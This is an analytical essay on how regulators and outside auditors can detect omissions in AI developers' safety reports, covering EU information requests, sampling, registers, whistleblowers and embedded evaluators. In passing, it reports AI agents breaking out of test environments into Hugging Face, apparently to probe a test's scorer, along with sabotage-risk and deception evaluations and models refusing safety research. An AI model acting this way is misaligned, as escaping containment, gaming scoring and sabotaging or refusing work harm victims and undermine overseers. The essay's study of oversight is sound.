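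The Midas Project's strongest case concerns loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates how likely and how severe such harm would be, and it defined three tiers. A tier-one model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests, while monitoring can't reliably detect whether a tier-three model is evading human control. The Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. Its self-improvement rating covers part of the subject, but a model that is poor at improving itself could still be good at deceiving its overseers.

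OpenAI promised tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and described most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It also said it would publish assessment details in system cards "or in other reporting", so a tier missing from a card doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped the assessment.

But OpenAI also wrote that it records the results in its Model Report, and that this report is also its California transparency report, which must be public. If OpenAI gave its loss-of-control results only to European officials, it has arguably not published something California requires. If the results aren't in the Model Report either, OpenAI may not have done an assessment it said it does. OpenAI told Forlini that the new framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements, but in the text OpenAI designates it as its SB 53 framework, which makes it binding.

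Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high hacking ability from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the group said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the model's safety report, where it said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Readers would use that same report to check whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

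The Midas Project could make this comparison only because OpenAI had made a specific promise. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, pointed out that companies choose their own rules and the law only makes them follow those rules. Other developers could avoid OpenAI's difficulty by promising less.

### Comparing filings in different countries

A company that sells the same product in several countries sends safety information to several regulators. If one regulator received a study that another didn't, someone who can see both regulators' files can find the omission.

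Axel Mie and Christina Rudén (2023) did this for pesticides, in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides in the European Union*. In a developmental neurotoxicity study, researchers typically give a pesticide to pregnant rats and then examine the brains and behaviour of the offspring. The US Environmental Protection Agency had required many companies to do such studies. EU rules didn't always require them, but a company that had done one had to include it when it applied for approval.

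Mie and Rudén identified 35 studies that companies had given to the American agency for pesticides they had also submitted for approval in the EU. The companies had not given nine of these studies (26 per cent) to the European authorities. Mie and Rudén found that seven of the nine had affected, or could have affected, a regulatory decision.

Companies replied that they had met the EU's requirements at the time. By comparing the two sets of files, Mie and Rudén could establish that the European authorities had assessed these pesticides without studies that already existed, whatever the companies had intended. The 26 per cent figure covers only studies that the American agency had received. It leaves out any study that a company kept from both the American and European authorities, so it is not an estimate of how many studies companies hide in general.

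AI developers also release the same models in Europe and the United States, so the AI Office could compare each Model Report with the transparency report that the developer publishes for California. Since the Model Report should be much fuller, an assessment that appears only in the Californian document would be a clear sign that the Model Report has a gap. The AI Office could also settle much of the argument about OpenAI's missing tiers by checking whether OpenAI's Model Reports contain them.

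California's officials are in a worse position because they can't read the Model Reports. Officials in Brussels and Sacramento both hold confidential documents, so they would need a confidentiality agreement before comparing their files. They could start by exchanging only the titles and dates of the tests in each file, which would reveal most gaps without exposing many secrets.

### Comparing results with a register

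A register of tests is better at revealing omissions because its entries are made before anyone knows the results. The best-known demonstration is *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008).

Before a trial, a drug company files a plan with the FDA that names the measurement that will decide whether the drug worked. Turner and colleagues searched the medical journals for each of the 74 trials that companies had registered with the agency for 12 antidepressants. The trials involved 12,564 patients.

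| FDA's judgment of the result | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Does not arise | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94 per cent) appeared positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials (51 per cent) to be positive. The drugs' average effect was 32 per cent larger in the articles than in the FDA's data.

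Turner and colleagues used the register to find two kinds of omission. Twenty-three trials had never been published, which no one could have discovered by reading the journals. Another 11 had been published in a misleadingly favourable form. The companies had told the FDA in advance which measurement would decide the outcome, so Turner and colleagues could see when an article emphasized one with a more favourable result.

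The study could not determine whether companies had not submitted the missing articles or journals had rejected them. The FDA had the full results throughout, so the omissions misled doctors and patients, not the regulator. Without a register, AI regulators are closer to the doctors' position.

### The EU's first requests for information

When only the developer has the missing document, officials have to ask for it. In August 2026, the AI Office first used its power to make such requests under Article 91 of the AI Act.

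Sources disagree on the date of the requests. Mondaq gives 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, quotes the title of the request, and on 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* carried an interview in which Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers that week. 29 August was a Saturday, and Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), so Mondaq's date probably comes from the announcement.

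#### What the Commission asked

In an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that requests about safety went to roughly ten companies with the most advanced models, and requests about copyright and training data went to roughly 20. She also confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. Euractiv and Mondaq put the copyright group alone at more than 30, but they may have confused it with the total.

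The safety questions covered three subjects:

- how companies protect their models from theft by people or by AI, and whether the models run in environments they can't break out of
- how much access companies give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations
- how companies monitor the use of a model after its release

The Commission sent the questions with guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. Virkkunen said the models had become so advanced that evaluating them required great expertise and enough time.

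#### Whether companies had to answer

Article 91 requires a developer to supply the information requested about its AI models, although the document's title, "Simple request for information", makes it sound optional. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), an October report by the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung, also describes the requests as binding. In some areas of EU law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for answering falsely. Mondaq describes such a rule for the AI Office's simple requests about AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the underlying models.

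The answers were therefore compulsory, but a company would not have been fined immediately for ignoring the first request. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send another request and could fine the company for ignoring that one too. A developer hoping to delay scrutiny of a release decision could gain some weeks this way, but it would attract more attention.

#### What is known of the replies

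On 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not mean that a company has broken the law, and the replies are not public.

Soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations. According to a report carried by Euronext, EU officials said both companies had briefed the Commission before going public, and left open whether the Commission would follow up more formally.

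On 14 October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating both companies over these break-ins. It said both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient before sending its requests. Constantin (2026) relays this claim in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but notes that The Next Web had not verified it.

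The claim fits a complaint that an AI Office official made in March, before the Commission could compel anyone to answer. The official said that some smaller companies had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Still, "insufficient" documents may simply not have covered what officials wanted to know. Gaps were also easier than usual for the AI Office to notice here, because it already knew that the break-ins had happened. It would have had no such starting point for a test that the public had never heard of.

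Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these break-ins, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. According to a summary of the Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed Commission official said the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the exemption covers the break-ins, a developer could refuse to discuss a test on a model it never released. It would have a much weaker reason to withhold tests on a released model, which the Act requires it to evaluate.

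None of the three reported subjects would have required companies to list every test they had run, so a company could have answered completely without mentioning a test it had abandoned. The requests are better suited to finding gaps in what companies say about security and outside evaluation. The Commission put similar questions to about ten companies at once, so it can compare their answers. If nine companies say how many days outside evaluators had with a model and the tenth doesn't, officials can ask the tenth for that number.

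### Checking a random sample

Once officials have a list of tests, they can ask for the records of some of them. Their chance of finding a problem depends on how many tests they check and how many have problems.

Suppose a developer lists 200 tests and has misreported four of them. An official picks 20 at random and compares each with its records. The chance that the sample misses all four is

(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.654

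The first fraction, 180/200, is the chance that the first misreported test is among the 180 the official doesn't check. If it is, the chance that the second is also unchecked is 179/199, and so on for the third and fourth. Multiplied together, the fractions give a chance of about 65 per cent that the official misses all four, so the chance of finding at least one is about 35 per cent.

To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the official would have to check 105 tests, more than half the list. Random checks work much better when a developer has misreported many tests than when it has misreported only the few that matter most:

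| Misreported tests out of 200 | Chance of finding at least one in 20 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 190 |
| 4 | 35% | 105 |
| 20 | 89% | 27 |

These figures hold only if a check always exposes a misreported test. If a check exposes one only half the time, the chance of catching a developer that misreported four tests falls from 35 to about 19 per cent.

The developer will file more than one report, which gives officials more chances to catch an omission. If it misreports four out of 200 tests in each of three reports in a row, and officials draw a new sample each time, the chance of catching it at least once rises to 72 per cent. A company that plans to deal with the AI Office for years may consider that too great a risk.

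Officials can also choose tests that look suspicious, as ECHA does with chemicals. Suppose an official picks out 40 tests because they concern the gravest risks or have surprisingly low scores. If all four misreported tests are among them, checking 20 of the 40 at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only two are, the chance is 76 per cent. Officials should also choose some checks entirely at random, because a developer that knew they always checked biology tests, for example, could be careful with those and careless with others.

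The calculation also works only if the developer can't influence which records are sampled, but under the EU's Code the developer draws its own samples. As a simple safeguard, the developer could number its records and send the list to the AI Office, which would then pick the sample.

#### Why a sample can't find an unlisted test

Suppose the developer ran 205 tests but listed only 200, leaving out the five worst. Because the official samples from the list, the official has no chance of picking one of those five, whether the sample is 20 tests or all 200.

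When officials check a sample of the tests listed in a summary safety report, a dishonest developer has a reason to leave out a bad result instead of misreporting it. That reason grows stronger as officials get better at checking the listed tests. Officials therefore also need a way to establish whether the list is complete.

### Registering tests before running them

If the developer had to register each test with the regulator before running it, the official could see that 205 tests were registered and only 200 reported, and could ask about the missing five by name. The developer would then have to explain why it left them out, though it might have good reasons.

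The developer would need to register the risk it meant to measure, the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and the score it would consider worrying. Officials could then also spot the kind of switch Turner and colleagues found, where a company reports a different measurement from the one it planned. For example, a developer that registered ten attempts at each task but reported only one would have to explain the change.

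European food law already has a system like this, which also covers pesticides. Since March 2021, companies and the EU laboratories they use have had to notify the European Food Safety Authority of studies commissioned to support an application. If a company leaves out a notified study without a valid reason, the authority treats its application as invalid. To hide a study done by an EU laboratory, a company would need the laboratory to break the law too. Mie and Rudén recommend that officials also compare applications with the lists of studies that certified laboratories keep.

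The system would be harder to run for AI because developers test their models automatically many times a day during training, and a register of every run would be useless to officials. A sensible rule would cover only tests of the serious risks named in the developer's framework, on a model it plans to release or use widely inside the company. Developers would probably argue, with some justification, that they discover what to test by trying things out, and that having to file a form before each experiment would discourage exploration. The rule could let them experiment without filing first, as long as they later reported any result that pointed to serious danger.

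AI developers could also evade registration more easily than drug companies. A drug company can't run a trial on hundreds of patients without involving doctors and hospitals, but an AI developer can run a biology test alone overnight. It could then register the test only if it liked the result.

Automatic logs would make omitting a test riskier. A developer's testing software could record each run with its date, and the developer could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of the log every day. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It would reveal nothing about the tests, so it would not raise the usual objections about secrecy. If officials later asked for the log, they could use the fingerprints to check that nobody had deleted a line. They still wouldn't see a test that staff had run outside the logging system, although those staff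 would know about it.

### Whistleblowers

Sometimes only employees can tell a regulator about a test that appears in no document. They can also explain why a result is missing, which helps the regulator judge whether the company acted in good faith.

Dinesh Thakur, a manager at the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, took part in an internal investigation that found the company had submitted fabricated test data to regulators. He contacted the FDA in 2005. The agency had received Ranbaxy's data for years, but Thakur could tell it which applications to look at. Even with his help, the case took until 2013, when Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

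SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

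Critics object that California's AI whistleblower protections cover too few people. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

The complaint is especially strong for omissions. In the invented biology case, the act would cover the scientist who ran the abandoned test. It might not cover an editor in the communications department who was told to delete the score of 60 from a draft, because editing isn't a safety role. Nor would it cover an outside contractor who graded the answers. Results often disappear as they pass from the people who run a test to the people who write about it, and the act mainly protects the people who run the test.

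California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap by protecting any employee who tells a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of state or federal law. The editor could rely on it if the deletion made the transparency report misleading. The editor would have less protection when reporting a danger that broke no law, and the contractor might not count as an employee under either law.

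The EU accepts reports from a wider group. The AI Office's whistleblower tool is open to people with a professional connection to a developer, including contractors and compliance staff, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). They can report in any EU language and answer officials' follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names. Follow-up questions are useful because a first message often leaves out details officials need, such as the name or date of a test.

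The AI Office also accepts complaints from companies that build products on a developer's model. Such a company might find that the model readily does something that, according to the documentation, it could not do. Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, but it requires them to identify themselves and doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers.

An employee's tip rarely proves an omission by itself, since the employee may have seen only part of the record or may have a grievance. But it can help officials make a more precise request. An official who knows that a second biology test took place in June can ask for its results, and the developer then cannot answer completely without mentioning that test.

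### Accidents

An accident may reveal an omission when every other method fails. Hugging Face discovered the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026 and announced it before anyone outside OpenAI knew where the attack had come from. The public therefore first learned of the problem from the victim rather than from a filing by the developer. OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests the following week, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

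Anthropic's case shows that a developer may fail to disclose a weakness because it hasn't noticed it. Help Net Security reports that the company believed its test environments were isolated, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. A summary saying that the tests ran in isolation would have been honest but mistaken. An official would not have found the mistake by reading the company's description of the setup, but might have found it before the models did by inspecting the network.

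Accidents reveal omissions late because a weakness can go a long time without causing visible harm. Suppose a developer's summary leaves out a test that revealed a dangerous weakness, and the weakness has a 2 per cent chance each month of causing a noticeable accident. The chance of no such accident in the first year is 0.98 to the twelfth power, or about 78 per cent. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and a year without a noticeable accident will have made the summary look more reliable than it was.

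Someone also has to connect the accident to its cause. Hugging Face's security staff detected the intruder, and OpenAI used its records to recognize its own models. A smaller victim might have blamed an ordinary criminal. Independent experts advising the AI Office fear that many incidents at AI companies go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews article.

An accident can make an old document much easier to read critically, once someone connects the two. After the July accident, readers of OpenAI's system cards had an obvious reason to look for the company's judgment on loss of control. Eight weeks later, the Midas Project published its complaint that the cards contained no such judgment.

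## What outside verification adds

The Midas Project could compare only the documents OpenAI had published. Someone who has read the underlying record or tested the model can check whether those documents are true and ask about anything they omit. In outside verification, a body that is neither the developer nor the regulator, or a government testing institute, does this checking. Its value to an official depends on what the outsider saw and how much of it they may report.

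### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, while at the highest, the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive it.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What a reader can conclude | What the auditor may miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
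|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one model through an API, usually for a few weeks, and a few internal documents | Standard tests revealed no glaring danger | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Key models with all safeguards removed, samples of test logs, records of release decisions and staff interviews, over several months | The company ran its tests as described and did not cherry-pick results in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
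| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and internal communications about safety, over several years | The audit's conclusion is highly likely to be true | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or collusion | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, the computing hardware and unannounced inspections, with several independent teams | The company's claims hold even if it is actively trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

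For an official worried about omissions, the biggest change is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. In the hypothetical biology case, an AAL-1 auditor could run its own tests and might discover that the model can solve 60 tasks with web search. It probably wouldn't learn about the abandoned test, because it largely accepts the company's account of its work. An AAL-2 auditor reads some of the logs and talks to the staff, so it has a fair chance of finding that test too.

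Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate very loosely that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For a developer at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Cost is therefore a weak objection to AAL-2, though finding enough qualified auditors may be harder than paying for them.

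### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work in ways that lead to catastrophe. METR's staff could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and asked for more information on more than two dozen points. They finished a draft review in two weeks. They examined Anthropic's reasoning and evidence but did not set out to repeat its experiments.

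METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* confirmed Anthropic's main conclusion, that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR also read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, which readers of that version could not assess. It judged that publishing them would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside.

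METR learned in private correspondence of problems that the report did not mention. One experiment measured how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological flaws and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR also learned that an automated scan of training tasks, meant to find any that might reward power-seeking, had failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks. Anthropic had done a basic human check of the tasks the scan missed.

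METR's main objection was that the model might have recognized Anthropic's tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring. Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's comments, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. An official who relied on the revised report alone would still have benefited from METR's review.

#### The missing survey answer

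METR's next review corrected a factual claim. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model was too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

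Five of them had at first answered differently. Three thought such a replacement likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had misunderstood the question or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, one of the five never gave a negative answer. The accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing answer.

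The survey's wording was a bigger problem, because the most sceptical answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 per cent. All 15 employees could have put the chance at 40 per cent, and Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but did not think the report's evidence established it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. An official told only that "METR agrees with Anthropic" would not know that METR found the report's evidence insufficient.

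The review has two versions. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result, so it removed its objection to that result from the updated version, which mentions it only in a footnote and an appendix. In that version, METR had no complaint about how the evidence was presented. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original, which assesses the report as METR received it.

METR had itself repeated the mistake a few weeks earlier, in its review of the sabotage report, which cited the same survey. It wrote that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones, and it learned about the missing answer only during the second review. The first review passed on the developer's error even though it involved capable people, an unredacted report and dozens of questions.

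### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the models' behaviour. They planned to spend two days there. After their draft reports raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided better data, bringing their time there to six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

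METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes a long account of the investigation's limits. Even if all three investigators had spent eight hours a day only reading transcripts, they would have had less than seven minutes for each one, and the transcripts were extremely long. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

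The investigation changed the public account of the incident. About 700 agents had taken part in the attack, which the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described as far more than people had believed. The agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, whereas many press reports had assumed they wanted to steal the answers.

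METR did not verify OpenAI's own report on the incident. It had not seen the report before publication, and the investigation's scope excluded confirming the report's claims, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned fixes. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigators would examine. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accurately describes METR and Redwood's role as an assessment of the models' behaviour, and names the security company CrowdStrike among the advisers OpenAI engaged to validate key findings. A hurried official could still take METR's name as approval of the whole report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report left out the specific prompt its researchers had given the agents.

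METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected its judgment calls in drafting and negotiating redactions. It stands by its substantive conclusions. The admission is a good reason to trust METR's candour, but other reviewers may feel the same pressure and not mention it.

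### A government tester's result

In the sabotage report, as METR quotes it, Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier models had sometimes refused to help with AI safety research. These refusals had not been a significant obstacle for Anthropic's own researchers, but they were "especially prevalent" in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

The institute's result qualified Anthropic's account without contradicting it, because the institute may have given the models different tasks. If Anthropic had described only its own experience, readers would have thought the refusals were less common. The institute's finding that Mythos 5 was more likely to compromise safety research similarly qualified a later system card.

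In both cases, Anthropic included the unwelcome result in its own document. A government institute doesn't depend on the developer's fees, but if the public learns of its findings only through the developer, the developer still decides how prominently to present them. The AI Office has more control because it can test models itself under Article 92. To use that power well, it needs a secure place to run the tests and people skilled at elicitation.

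### Embedded evaluators

Outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo would gain from such a system, but the incident is strong evidence for its point because the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

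In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. The team has six members, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. This is an improvement on the two earlier reviews, when Anthropic could have blocked publication.

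Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. An intermediate tier of evaluators will get more information and won't need the company's approval to publish.

On 5 November, METR published its first findings under the new arrangement, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's broadest conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

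METR found that the redactions in the February sabotage report hid little of importance. With better access in the autumn, it saw more sensitive evidence, so it had more to leave out. Its autumn conclusions probably rest on a better understanding of the company, but outsiders are less able to check them. That matters because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about them.

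#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of its models | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
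| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's assignment comes closest to verifying a safety summary because Transluce will review the scope and quality of the tests that OpenAI runs on its own models (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

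Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, trade secrecy or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it for being unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly how these limits affected its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the pilot.

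Apollo may not publish what an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects readers from one employee's mistake or grudge. It also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that only employees can provide, such as an account of a test the company ran but never wrote up. If OpenAI refuses to attest to a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

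In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. That is a fair reading of the terms. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it also presents them as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The accord is weaker than Altman's promise, so OpenAI could meet it and still not provide employee-level access.

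### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Its first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its managers might not want to embarrass a business partner. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

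The relationship between a developer and an outside verifier can also be awkward when the developer pays no fee. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining suggests independence, but a company that might get another offer has some reason to be agreeable.

Choosing the reviewer matters even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 safety summaries contain a serious omission, and that an auditor finds such an omission 70 per cent of the time and never objects to a sound summary. The auditor would approve 930 summaries, of which 30 (3.2 per cent) contain a serious omission.

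Now suppose each developer can hire three such auditors and publish only a favourable report. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one misses a given serious omission is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. Developers could then get approval for 966 summaries, of which 66 (6.8 per cent) contain a serious omission. The published reports would look the same as before, and each auditor would be just as accurate.

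One remedy is to make developers disclose every auditor they engage, including those whose reports they never publish. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Under Anthropic's early agreements with METR, Anthropic could veto the reviews, but METR could say publicly that it was carrying them out. Readers who knew about a review could have noticed if it never appeared and inferred, as economists expect, that it was probably unfavourable.

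### Rotation, accreditation and liability

Brundage and colleagues would require a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. For the higher levels of assurance, they want someone other than the company to pay the auditor. A levy on developers that the regulator distributes to auditors would do this. New York will similarly charge developers to fund the state's new office.

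Regulators could also make developers change auditors every few years, so that no auditor could count on keeping a client by pleasing it. But each new auditor would have to learn how the company works, and AAL-3 calls for a lead auditor that stays for several years and keeps checking that its earlier conclusions still hold. There are also few organisations to rotate between, and METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Changing the people who lead the audit, and having a second organisation repeat part of it, would preserve more knowledge than replacing the auditor.

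Accreditation would set a minimum standard of skill and independence. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees companies' financial auditors. The new body could revoke accreditation, so auditors would risk losing it over a careless report, as well as losing business from an unhappy client. But accreditation shouldn't depend on paperwork alone, because METR had both expertise and independence and still repeated the mistake about the survey.

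Making auditors liable for negligence would give them another reason to be careful, but it could also lead them to fill their reports with disclaimers, or drive out nonprofits that charge no fee and can't afford a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. That seems a better balance while the field is small, as long as the protection doesn't cover auditors who claim to have checked something they never saw.

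### The audit report is another summary

An official who reads an auditor's report instead of the developer's is still reading a summary of evidence that someone else selected. The auditor usually has less reason to mislead than the developer, but the official still needs to know what the auditor saw and what they left out.

The value of an auditor's approval depends heavily on the auditor's access. In the example of 1,000 summaries, an auditor that saw only a selected part of the record might find 20 per cent of the serious omissions instead of 70 per cent. It would approve 980 summaries, and 80 of them (8.2 per cent) would contain a serious omission. Without any audit the figure would be 10 per cent, so the official would learn very little from this auditor's approval, even though its report might sound as confident as the better auditor's.

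Officials can protect themselves by asking the auditor to list what it requested but did not receive, which claims it checked itself, and which it accepted from the company. They should also ask for both the first and final versions of its findings. In the case of the employee survey, an official who read only the main text of the updated review would not have learned about the missing answer.

Having verifiers report directly to the regulator would solve much of the redaction problem. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November assessment to keep it from competitors, and OpenAI gave a similar reason for limiting METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of its agents' reasoning. Neither reason justifies withholding the material from a regulator that can keep it confidential. California's November proposals would have verifiers send their findings to the state unredacted, while Illinois's audit law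 leaves the underlying record with the company and its auditor. In Europe, the AI Office could probably ask Anthropic for the redacted evidence under Article 91 if the AI Office needed it to assess compliance.

For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues go further and propose that an oversight body receive the unredacted reports and inspect the audits. Inspectors could check a few of an audit's conclusions without repeating the whole audit, by asking the auditor for the evidence behind each and tracing it back to the developer's logs. In the survey case, that would have meant asking for all 16 answers.

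## What follows when an omission is found

Suppose that, three months after the model went on sale, an official at the AI Office asks for the biology developer's logs and finds the 60 solved tasks. The official could ask the company to correct one page, or start a process that ends with a large fine or the model's withdrawal. The right response depends on why the result was missing and what the official would have done if the company had reported it.

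| Response | What it involves | Available to the AI Office? | Available to California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to correct | The developer adds the missing result | Yes | Officials can ask, but SB 53 sets out no procedure |
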